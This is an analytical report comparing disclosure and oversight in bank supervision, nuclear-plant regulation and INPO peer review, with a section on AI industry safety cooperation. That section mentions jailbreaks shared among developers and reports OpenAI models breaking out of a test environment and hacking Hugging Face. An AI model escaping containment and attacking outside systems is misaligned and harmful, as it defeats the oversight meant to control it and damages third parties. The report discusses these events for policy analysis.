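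Some banks have already gamed the stress test. In the late 2010s, several bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. These hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But Barr explains that keeping them in place would have become ruinously expensive as a real recession approached.

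Banks argue that a model that sets a legal requirement should not be secret, and their trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its stress-test models and scenarios for comment. Governor Stephen Miran said that public scrutiny would strengthen trust and improve regulation over time, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

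Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argues against disclosing the Fed's stress-test models. Banks could move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and if they all did so, they would be exposed to the same underestimated risks. They would also object to every assumption that raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that lowered them. Three of the redesigned models would have made banks' capital after the 2024 or 2025 tests look about $115 billion higher. The Fed expected changes to its model of bank revenue to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

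Barr's alternative is to stop using the test to set capital requirements, raise ordinary capital requirements to compensate, and keep the models secret while still publishing each bank's result. That seems the better compromise, because investors would still learn how each bank did and banks would lose most of their reason to game the test. But, as Barr admits, capital requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely.

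The Fed chose openness on 30 September 2026, when it voted 6–1, with Barr dissenting, to invite comments on its stress-test scenarios and models every year. In the same vote, it decided to average each bank's results over two years, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The averaging starts in 2028. Bao (2026), in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

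Large banks' capital fell by less in the June 2026 stress test than in any other since the 2020 reform (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). This might reflect safer banks or an easier test, since Barr had described the proposed 2026 scenario as mild by past standards. Tests can also miss a bank's most important risk. SVB was not yet subject to the Fed's test, and the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of its bonds.

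### Changes to supervision in 2025 and 2026

Supervisors have been narrowing what they criticize. In autumn 2025 the Fed told examiners to focus on "material financial risk". On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted similar standards, which restrict supervisory warnings and enforcement actions over process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The next month, a new rule made nearly 200 more banks eligible for examination every 18 months instead of every year, Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reports.

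The Fed also changed its separate rating system for the largest banks, so that a bank no longer automatically loses its "well managed" status because of one bad component. Campbell's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (2026) reports that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets had that status by June 2026, up sharply from 2024. Some of the rise must come from the new scoring. SVB's only failing component in 2022 was governance, so it would apparently have counted as well managed under the new system.

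On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026), a council of bank regulators, finished the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The revision kept the six components but tied them more closely to risks that could materially affect a bank's finances. Each agency still has to adopt the changes, and the OCC will use the old system until it does (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026).

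The management rating caused the most argument. Banks had suggested dropping it, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. Bowman (2026) told the Senate that critics saw it as arbitrary and subjective, and that banks with plenty of capital and cash had often failed to qualify as well managed. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objected that less scrutiny of management would make regulators miss early signs of trouble. SVB's case supports Rossi's objection. Its capital and earnings looked healthy in 2022, and poor management was one of the few weaknesses that examiners marked down in time. Bowman is right that a subjective score is easy to abuse, but measurable signs of trouble often appear late.

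Banks and supervisors also complained that the proposal did not define "material financial risk", as Campbell reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026). An examiner who must prove that a risk is material before criticizing it may wait too long, which is close to what SVB's examiners described.

Secrecy is loosening in some places and tightening in others. The Fed has begun publishing its examiners' manuals and has commissioned an outside review of the 2023 bank failures. In July 2026 regulators agreed to limit how they send and store the most sensitive examination data, and to tell banks within 72 hours if that data is compromised (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). Regulators are an obvious target for hackers because they hold many banks' secrets, and in 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had got into its email.

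The FDIC and the OCC have separately proposed letting banks share some confidential supervisory information without prior approval. In *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), Morrison Foerster welcomes this as a relief for banks, their outside advisers and the financial technology firms they work with. Comments closed on 5 October. The proposals would make it easier for a bank to discuss its examination with people it chooses, but would not give depositors or investors a right to see its rating.

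## What must nuclear operators tell their regulator, and did it make plants safer?

American nuclear operators must report a fixed list of events, some of them within an hour, and the public can read most of the reports. Serious events at their plants have become much rarer since 2000. Reporting probably helped, but every plant has the same duties, so there are no non-reporting plants to compare them with. Some of the industry's worst failures happened after an operator had filed an accurate report that nobody used, or a misleading one that the regulator believed.

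### From the licence to the first mishap

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. A company that wants to build one traditionally submits a preliminary safety analysis report with its application for a construction permit, and a final version before it may run the plant. In the report, the company describes the site and the design, works through possible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, and argues that the plant could withstand each without releasing dangerous amounts of radioactivity. NRC engineers question the company about the report, often for years, and the NRC relies on the report when deciding whether to grant the licence.

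The operator must keep the report up to date and send the NRC a revision at least every two years. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes to the plant need approval first. An operator can usually replace a pump with a similar one without approval. It needs approval if the change would alter the operating limits written into its licence, or if it meets any of eight tests. One test is whether the change would increase the frequency of an accident by more than a minimal amount, and another is whether it would make a new type of accident possible. The operator applies these tests itself, but it must keep a written record that inspectors can read.

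Under 10 CFR 50.72, how quickly an operator must phone the NRC depends on the event. The operator has one hour after declaring an emergency, four hours after a running reactor shuts down automatically (a "scram"), and eight hours after finding that an important safety barrier is seriously degraded.

For most significant events, 10 CFR 50.73 also requires the operator to file a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovering the event. The report explains what happened, why, how dangerous it was and what the operator will do to prevent a repeat. The NRC posts the phone notices on its website and the written reports in a public database, leaving out security details and trade secrets.

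A nuclear operator cannot delay reporting a scram by taking longer to decide whether it was important, as a listed company can with a cyberattack. Some triggers, however, require judgement, such as whether a fault "could have prevented" a safety system from working. Operators sometimes report such faults as a precaution and later withdraw the reports, as the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* notes.

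The NRC created the notification rule in February 1980, less than a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The rule originally listed 12 types of event that operators had to report within an hour. The NRC later dropped some of them and gave operators more time to report the less urgent ones.

Suppliers must also report. Under 10 CFR Part 21, a company must notify the NRC within two days of learning of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, and the NRC can fine a director who knowingly fails to do so. A manufacturer that has sold the same faulty valve to 30 plants can notice a pattern even when each plant may have seen only one failure.

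Another rule, 10 CFR 50.9, requires everything an operator tells the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Information is material if it matters to the NRC's decisions, rather than to investors'. If an operator recognizes that something has significant implications for public safety, the rule also requires it to tell the NRC within two working days, even if no other reporting requirement applies.

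The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, so it does not rely only on what operators send. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room and read the operator's internal problem reports, which can number thousands a year. The NRC generally limits inspectors to seven years at one site to keep them from growing too close to the staff. Bank regulators rotate their examiners for the same reason.

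### How a report becomes a lesson

An event at the Byron plant in Illinois shows how reporting is supposed to work. On 30 January 2012 an insulator broke, which disconnected one of the three conductors bringing in outside electricity. Byron's protective equipment did not detect the fault, so safety equipment stayed connected to a bad supply and the backup generators did not take over. Operators worked out what was wrong after about eight minutes and disconnected the supply by hand. That July the NRC asked every operating plant whether it had the same weakness. Most did, and the industry agreed to install equipment that could detect the fault.

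Operators also learn directly from each other's reports. When the NRC (2021) asked for comments on its notification rule, several industry commenters named licensee event reports among their main sources of operating experience. They also relied on inspection reports, the NRC's general warnings and a confidential industry database.

The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to measure how close an event at a plant came to a meltdown, which isn't always clear from how alarming it seemed. A precursor is an event that could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, or a period when important safety equipment was out of action. Analysts use a mathematical model of the plant to calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was, treating whatever failed as having failed and giving everything else its usual chance of failing. The NRC counts an event as a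 precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000.

On 10 August 2020 a windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa for about a day. The reactor shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, but debris began to clog the filters on a cooling-water system that the generators needed. Operators bypassed the filters, and the core was not damaged. NRC analysts estimated the conditional probability of core damage, given the storm and the power loss, at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250.

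As a simplified example, suppose there was a 1% chance that both generators would fail during the day, and an 8% chance that the staff would then fail to cool the core by other means. The probability of core damage would be 0.01 × 0.08, or 0.0008. These two inputs are made up to match the published result, and the real model adds up many such combinations. The plant released no dangerous radiation, and most people would have heard only about the storm, but the published figure was 800 times the threshold for a precursor.

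When equipment is broken but nothing else happens, the added risk depends on how long it stays broken. If a failed pump raises the yearly probability of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, and the operator takes three months to notice, the added probability is a quarter of 4 in 100,000, or 1 in 100,000. This would count as a precursor even if the plant never needed the pump during those months.

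These estimates let the NRC compare very different failures at different plants. But their accuracy depends on the models, and analysts can badly underestimate the risk of a kind of failure that nobody thought to include.

### A known warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, letting water escape from the reactor's cooling system. An instrument reading misled the operators into thinking the system was full, so they shut off the emergency pumps that were refilling it. They found and isolated the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the fuel was unharmed. The precursor programme later estimated the probability of core damage at about 7%.

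The plant reported the event, and both the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned colleagues that operators at other plants could make the same mistake, and urged the company to send them new instructions. His memo stalled inside the company. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators also cut back the emergency pumps, but they took more than two hours to isolate the valve, and about half the core melted.

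Ben-Shahar and Schneider's usual explanations for failed disclosure don't fit this case well. Some engineers who read about the 1977 event understood it, and both the manufacturer and the NRC could have warned other plants. But neither had made anyone responsible for turning one plant's report into instructions for the rest. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience, and the industry began its own confidential peer reviews.

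### False reports and a willing regulator

Davis-Besse had a different kind of failure 25 years later. In 2001, after another plant found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel, the NRC asked plants with similar designs to check theirs, and wanted the most vulnerable to do so by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its next refuelling shutdown. It told the NRC that earlier inspections had covered the lid, although thick deposits of boric acid had kept its staff from seeing parts of it.

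NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down but settled for a compromise date in February 2002. In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure water. NRC analysts later estimated that this and other faults at the plant had added 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170, to the probability of core damage over a year. That was more than seven times the figure for the Iowa storm.

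The corrosion had probably been growing for several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. Its signs, such as air filters that kept clogging with rust, each looked like a minor maintenance problem. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries later convicted two former workers of misleading the NRC.

The duty to give accurate information let the government punish the company, but it did not help the NRC notice that the information was false, because finding that out required someone to look at the lid. The NRC's inspector general also found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision to wait. The NRC already had serious grounds for concern and the power to act on them, so better information might not have been enough.

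In Japan, an insider exposed false records that the regulator had missed. Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for General Electric, told the government in 2000 that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed damage at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The regulator gave his name to TEPCO and did not make the matter public until August 2002, when it announced 29 suspected cases of false or concealed inspection findings at three plants, going back to the 1980s. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

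In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The false records did not cause the disaster, but the investigating commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulator. TEPCO and the regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. TEPCO did not fix this weakness, and the regulator did not require it to.

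The Japanese regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so its deference had a more obvious cause than the deference of American bank examiners. Japan replaced the regulator with a more independent agency in 2012.

### Why serious events became rarer

The United States has not had another meltdown since 1979, but this is weak evidence of safety. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since then. If each reactor had a one in 4,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing none in 4,000 reactor-years. Less serious events are more informative because there are more of them.

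The yearly number of precursors has fallen by about 60% since 2000, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, an NRC staff paper (King, 2026). There have been about half as many scrams a year on average since 2020 as in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. Inspectors made about 70% fewer findings per year above the lowest level of safety significance after 2015 than between 2000 and 2014.

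The precursor count is the best evidence of the three because the NRC has used fairly consistent criteria and the count is about danger to the core. Inspection findings depend partly on what inspectors look for and how they rate what they find. King acknowledges that some of the fall in findings came from new thresholds for security problems. Thirteen reactors closed over the period and four started or restarted, but the results are essentially the same per operating reactor.

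These figures show that plants improved, but not why. The main reporting duties existed by 2000, so their introduction cannot explain a decline that began afterwards. The duties could still have contributed gradually, as plants fixed faults that earlier reports had revealed. King attributes much of the drop in serious findings to changes in the plants that made any one equipment failure less dangerous. Some of those changes must have come from reported events, as at Byron, but the NRC also ordered plants to buy portable pumps and generators after Fukushima.

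Financial incentives may also have made plants safer. From the late 1990s, many American plants began selling electricity at market prices, so their owners lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not worsen when plants moved to such owners, and improved on some measures. Owners who want to avoid unplanned shutdowns have good reason to read about other plants' mistakes, so the profit motive may have made the reports more useful. Nobody has convincingly separated these effects.

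### Does the paperwork make plants safer?

Nuclear companies have long complained that much of the documentation adds cost without improving safety. After Three Mile Island, plant operators objected that the NRC's detailed standards were distracting them from significant safety problems, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). Pressure from Congress in the 1990s led to the Reactor Oversight Process of 2000, which concentrates inspections on the greatest risks. In Britain, a government taskforce concluded in 2025 that safety cases, the equivalent of safety analysis reports, had grown in volume and complexity, and that the whole system required more process than the risks warranted (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026).

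The American company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one small reactor design for certification. Its application ran to about 12,000 pages. But much of the money went on designing and testing the reactor, which a careful company would have had to do anyway. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much less NuScale would have spent if the NRC had asked only for what affected its decision.

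The complaint is much weaker for event reports. In analyzing its notification rule, the NRC estimated that dropping several kinds of phone notice would save operators about $4 million in running costs over the plants' remaining 1,431 reactor-years. That is about $2,800 per reactor per year, which is trivial for a nuclear plant. A better argument for dropping some notices is that they distract staff from dealing with an event in the first hours after it happens.

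Davis-Besse complicates both sides of this argument. FirstEnergy sent the NRC many documents about the reactor lid in 2001, and more would not have helped if they had been equally misleading. But critics who want to concentrate on significant problems have to identify them early, and the clogged filters did not look significant.

### The rewrite of the NRC's rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules within 18 months (Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026)). That deadline passed in November 2026 with much of the work unfinished. The NRC finalized its first major change to the reactor rules under the order only in October. The change lets companies support a licence application with test results from government demonstration reactors if they identify differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).

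The two proposals that matter most for disclosure are not yet final, so the existing duties still apply. As of September, the NRC planned to complete both proposals in February and March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

The larger proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* of July 2026, would require preliminary safety analysis reports to contain only enough detail for the NRC to make its legally required findings. Operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change to a plant does not need prior approval. An operator with an acceptable programme for checking its computer models could also change some of its methods of analysis without prior approval. The NRC expects the whole proposal to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion, though most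 of the provisions do not concern reporting.

Numerical estimates could make the approval rule clearer, since "more than minimal" is vague. They would also give more weight to the operator's model. Relying on that model is reasonable for equipment with a long record of failures, but riskier for problems like the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which hardly anyone thought could happen so fast.

The other proposal, from September, would update the rules on defect reports and on notices of non-emergency events. It would also cut routine reporting and record-keeping (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). Comments closed on 9 November (PRIA, *NRC Speeds Up Nuclear License Reviews for Cleaner Energy Rush*, 2026). The industry has wanted such a change since 2018, when its trade association asked the NRC to abolish all non-emergency phone notices.

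An earlier NRC draft would have kept the four-hour notice for scrams but dropped others, including those for discharges of emergency cooling water into the reactor and for faults that could have disabled a safety function. Operators would still have had to send written reports on many of these events within 60 days. Industry commenters who regularly read the phone notices told the NRC that their organizations could manage without them. The NRC also reasoned that it could follow these events in other ways. That is plausible, since resident inspectors hear about most problems at their plants, but the NRC would then rely more on those inspectors.

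However, inspectors will spend less time on routine checks. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes that, together with earlier ones, cut baseline inspections by 38%. A typical plant will get 1,245 hours a year instead of 2,018, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). Every plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, but the NRC eliminated five of their inspection procedures and moved the most important parts into others. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that inspectors using those five had found few problems.

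That is a fair reason to cut a procedure, although operators may have kept some areas in good order because they knew inspectors would check them. One commissioner voted for the inspection cuts but warned, in the NRC's record of the vote, that "the devil will be in the details". The NRC will also record fewer findings of very low significance. Operators must still correct those problems, but future analysts will have fewer minor findings to connect. At least one NRC employee formally objected to this change, and the agency has kept the objection confidential.

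The NRC has also narrowed the work of its independent panel of safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Under a rule announced in November, the panel will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The White House now reviews the NRC's significant rules before the NRC issues them, which it historically did not do for independent agencies, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026).

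Some supporters of faster licensing also want the NRC to disclose more about itself. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* backs much of the rewrite of the NRC's rules but asks for safeguards. It also urges the NRC to publish what its staff sends to the commissioners and how each commissioner votes. Outsiders could then check whether the commissioners had overruled their engineers.

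## Why did nuclear operators share their mistakes in confidence?

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 because the accident at Three Mile Island threatened all of them. A utility in Georgia that had done nothing wrong faced the same frightened public and the same regulator as the plant's operator in Pennsylvania. Through INPO, operators inspect each other's plants and tell each other far more about their faults than they publish. These practices have probably made the plants safer, but they relied on conditions that AI companies mostly lack.

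### Why the utilities joined

The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, criticized the industry for failing to learn from earlier events, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, by INPO's longtime head Zack Pate, quotes the commission's view that obeying government rules does not guarantee safety, and that the industry must also set and police its own standards. The utilities' chief executives had already incorporated INPO by the time the commission released its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*.

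They also had money at stake. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, federal law makes every reactor owner contribute up to about $166 million per reactor at current rates. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for another company's accident. In 1979 the limit was $5 million per reactor, so the utilities probably feared these payments less than the possibility that a second accident would close the whole industry.

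Operators had little to lose by sharing their mistakes, because most utilities were regional monopolies and state regulators set their prices. A utility in Ohio could teach one in Florida how to maintain a valve without losing customers.

### Visits, grades and embarrassment

INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, according to its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Plants lend it about a third of its technical staff, usually for 18 to 24 months. It also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The people on loan take what they learn back to their plants, which may be as useful as the inspections.

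A plant receives a major visit about every two years. The largest teams have 18 to 25 experts, who watch people at work and test control-room crews in simulated emergencies. They judge the plant against standards that often go beyond what the law requires. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

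At the end, INPO gives the utility's chief executive an overall grade for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the grades grew out of a 1983 meeting of chief executives, because managers wanted to know more precisely how they compared.

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, based partly on interviews with people in the industry, describes how Pate then put the latest grades on a screen at an annual meeting, company by company, in front of all the chief executives. An executive could ignore a critical report on his desk more easily than a low grade that all his colleagues had seen. The others also had a reason to press him, because an accident at his plant could close theirs.

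Low grades also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The utilities collectively own this insurer and pay for each other's losses, so they have a strong interest in accurate grades. INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to improve, which would make it hard for the member to get insurance, but as of 2007 it had never done so.

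### From one plant to all of them

INPO also began turning one plant's mishap into instructions for the others, a job nobody had before Three Mile Island. Members send it reports of events and equipment failures. The reports it considers most pressing are due within six business days, while the NRC allows 60 days for most written reports.

INPO's analysts look for faults that could recur elsewhere and send their findings to every member. The two lower levels of report are for information only, but the two highest contain recommendations that members must act on, and INPO checks at a later visit whether they have.

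After workers found the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor lid in 2002, INPO told every plant to discuss the case with its managers and assess its own attitude to safety. It also told plants to find and resolve any abnormal condition that nobody could readily explain. Davis-Besse's clogged air filters were the kind of condition this instruction covered. INPO's teams had been visiting the plant while acid was eating through the lid, but their visits did not prevent the damage.

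### What the regulator sees

The NRC gets some of INPO's operating data and general documents, and its staff can watch some plant visits if the members concerned agree. In 2007 INPO said it encouraged plants to let NRC staff read their evaluations on site. If INPO finds something that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility to report it. If the utility does not, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

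The public sees much less. INPO does not publish its grades or evaluations, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold INPO reports it had received voluntarily. Good grades sometimes become public anyway. For example, the IBEW, an electrical workers' union, announced that Arkansas Nuclear One had risen from a reported 3 to a 1. Outsiders are less likely to hear when a plant's grade gets worse.

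INPO defends secrecy by arguing that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust outsiders not to use their words against them. This argument is more convincing for INPO than for bank supervision, because INPO depends much more on what people choose to tell it, and many of its inspectors will soon face inspection themselves. But secrecy also prevents people living near a badly graded plant from pressing its owner to improve, and outside researchers from testing whether low grades predict trouble.

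### How much credit INPO deserves

The plants' performance improved substantially. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic shutdowns a year and produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power. By 2007 most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and a typical plant produced more than 91% of what it could have. These are INPO's own numbers, but operators must also report shutdowns to the NRC, so INPO could not easily have exaggerated the trend.

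INPO's grades are less useful as evidence. The number of plants graded 1 or 2 stayed fairly constant up to 2007 because INPO kept raising its standards. The shutdown rate rose for a time in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years. INPO aims to halve serious equipment and operating events from their 2021 level but admits that this is proving difficult.

Rees argues that self-regulation worked remarkably well in the nuclear industry. He calls it "communitarian regulation", meaning that the members of an industry hold each other to shared standards. His account explains well how this peer pressure worked, but it can't show how much safer INPO made the plants, because every nuclear utility joined at the start and there were no similar plants outside INPO to compare them with.

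Other things changed at the same time. The NRC imposed many new requirements after 1979, and operators gained experience with reactors that had been fairly new. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry and its regulators have to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. A 1998 modelling study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and higher output, but that result depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without that work.

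Operators also had a financial motive. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, raising output from 63% to 91% of the maximum means about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $100 million at $40 each. This motive grew stronger at about half of the country's reactors when utilities sold them to companies that charged market prices for power. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under price regulation. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions and fires, and their workers received less radiation, but the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

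But half of the sales took place in 2001 or later, well after most of the fall in automatic shutdowns, so competition cannot explain most of the improvement. The study also does not measure INPO's effect, because both groups of reactors belonged to it.

*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that American plants were substantially more reliable than those in other rich countries, including countries that had opened their electricity markets earlier and more fully. This is consistent with INPO having helped, but American plants also differ in their regulator and owners, and a reliable plant is not necessarily a safe one. INPO probably deserves a good share of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

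### When peer pressure was not enough

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of private criticism. For years INPO had urged the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and within months its president resigned and its chairman announced his early retirement.

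INPO's criticism had far more influence once the NRC had closed the plant. Similarly, Hausman thinks the profit motive improved safety only because a strong regulator could shut down unsafe plants.

Nieh has justified cutting NRC inspections partly by pointing to the strength of the industry's own safety culture, which INPO does much to maintain. This argument is worrying because, if INPO's influence depends on utilities fearing the NRC, relying on INPO as a reason to inspect less could weaken both. The NRC could still close a plant, but with fewer inspections it might take longer to notice that it should.

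Another weakness is that INPO depends on the companies it grades. They fund it, and their executives make up its whole board apart from INPO's own chief executive. They could weaken its standards if enough of them wanted to. They haven't obviously done so, presumably because each gains when INPO is strict with the others, but that reason would disappear if most of them came to see safety work as an unnecessary cost.

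New reactor companies may already see it that way. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO developed for large reactors. INPO says it is in contact with most of the leading new companies, and insurers may eventually push them to join. For now, many of the new companies have only designs, so they have no operating plant that another company's accident could close.

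The same method had weaker results abroad. Operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster (World Nuclear News, *INPO chooses new leader*). Like INPO, WANO sent teams of peers to review plants, but before 2011 it did so less often and had much less power over members that ignored its advice. Its members worked under many governments, some with weak regulators, and most had no shared insurer to penalize them for a bad review.

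TEPCO belonged to WANO but did not protect Fukushima Daiichi against a large tsunami, partly because WANO's reviews concentrated on how people ran a plant and paid little attention to its design. After the disaster, WANO agreed to review plants more often and to examine how well they were prepared for severe accidents.

### Could AI companies do the same?

The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers set up in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement does not cover Chinese developers or SpaceX, which makes the Grok models.

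The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement under which member companies may share information about flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get around safeguards, and about attempts to steal or manipulate models. They may also share information about dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. Companies may use what they learn only for safety and security.

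The agreement has had some success. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols and used them to improve their systems. That is plausible, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, much as the same valve may stick at several nuclear plants. In November 2026 the forum also proposed a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). However, outsiders cannot check how much members share. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so it is unclear how or whether members enforce it.

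Jailbreaks are also fairly easy to share, since they mostly show what attackers can do, whereas INPO's members report their own mistakes. The forum's categories might cover a model that escaped from a test, but they do not obviously cover the staff errors that let it escape. The forum has not announced anything like INPO's visits, grades or link to insurance.

The forum also thinks that sharing information with it should not trigger a duty to report to the government, because companies would then share less. INPO's members accepted an arrangement that gives them privacy from the public but requires INPO to make sure the NRC hears about violations, and they have kept sharing information with it for more than 40 years. The forum's concern is reasonable, but INPO's record suggests it is overstated.

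AI companies only partly share a fate. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-giganter inngår samarbeid etter historisk dataangrep* reported that more than 30 technology companies formed a security alliance soon afterwards. They evidently saw a common danger, but the alliance's purpose is to develop tools against cyberattacks, and its members did not agree to inspect each other.

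A serious AI accident might bring strict rules for every developer, as Three Mile Island did for every utility, but a smaller one may only send OpenAI's customers to Anthropic or Google. That gives a company a reason to hide the kind of near misses that INPO collects. Competition also makes detailed sharing riskier, because a report on a model's dangerous new capability may show a rival how far ahead the company is and how it got there. Companies also have to avoid breaking competition law when they cooperate.

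The largest difference is that no federal agency licenses frontier AI models, so a developer that ignores its peers does not face the threat that finally made Philadelphia Electric change. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Li Jia writes in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn that it might set rules for reporting incidents and accredit independent auditors.

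The AI companies' planned standards body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join that authority, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. The AI companies' plan, as reported, includes no such supervision. It would also leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, whereas INPO included every nuclear utility from the start.

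## Did registering drug trials stop companies hiding bad results?

Registration has made it harder for drug companies to hide failed trials but hasn't stopped them completely. Researchers still post many results late or not at all, and universities have a worse record than companies. American law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for missing results, but by July 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for the American market, had not imposed any.

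### How failed trials disappeared

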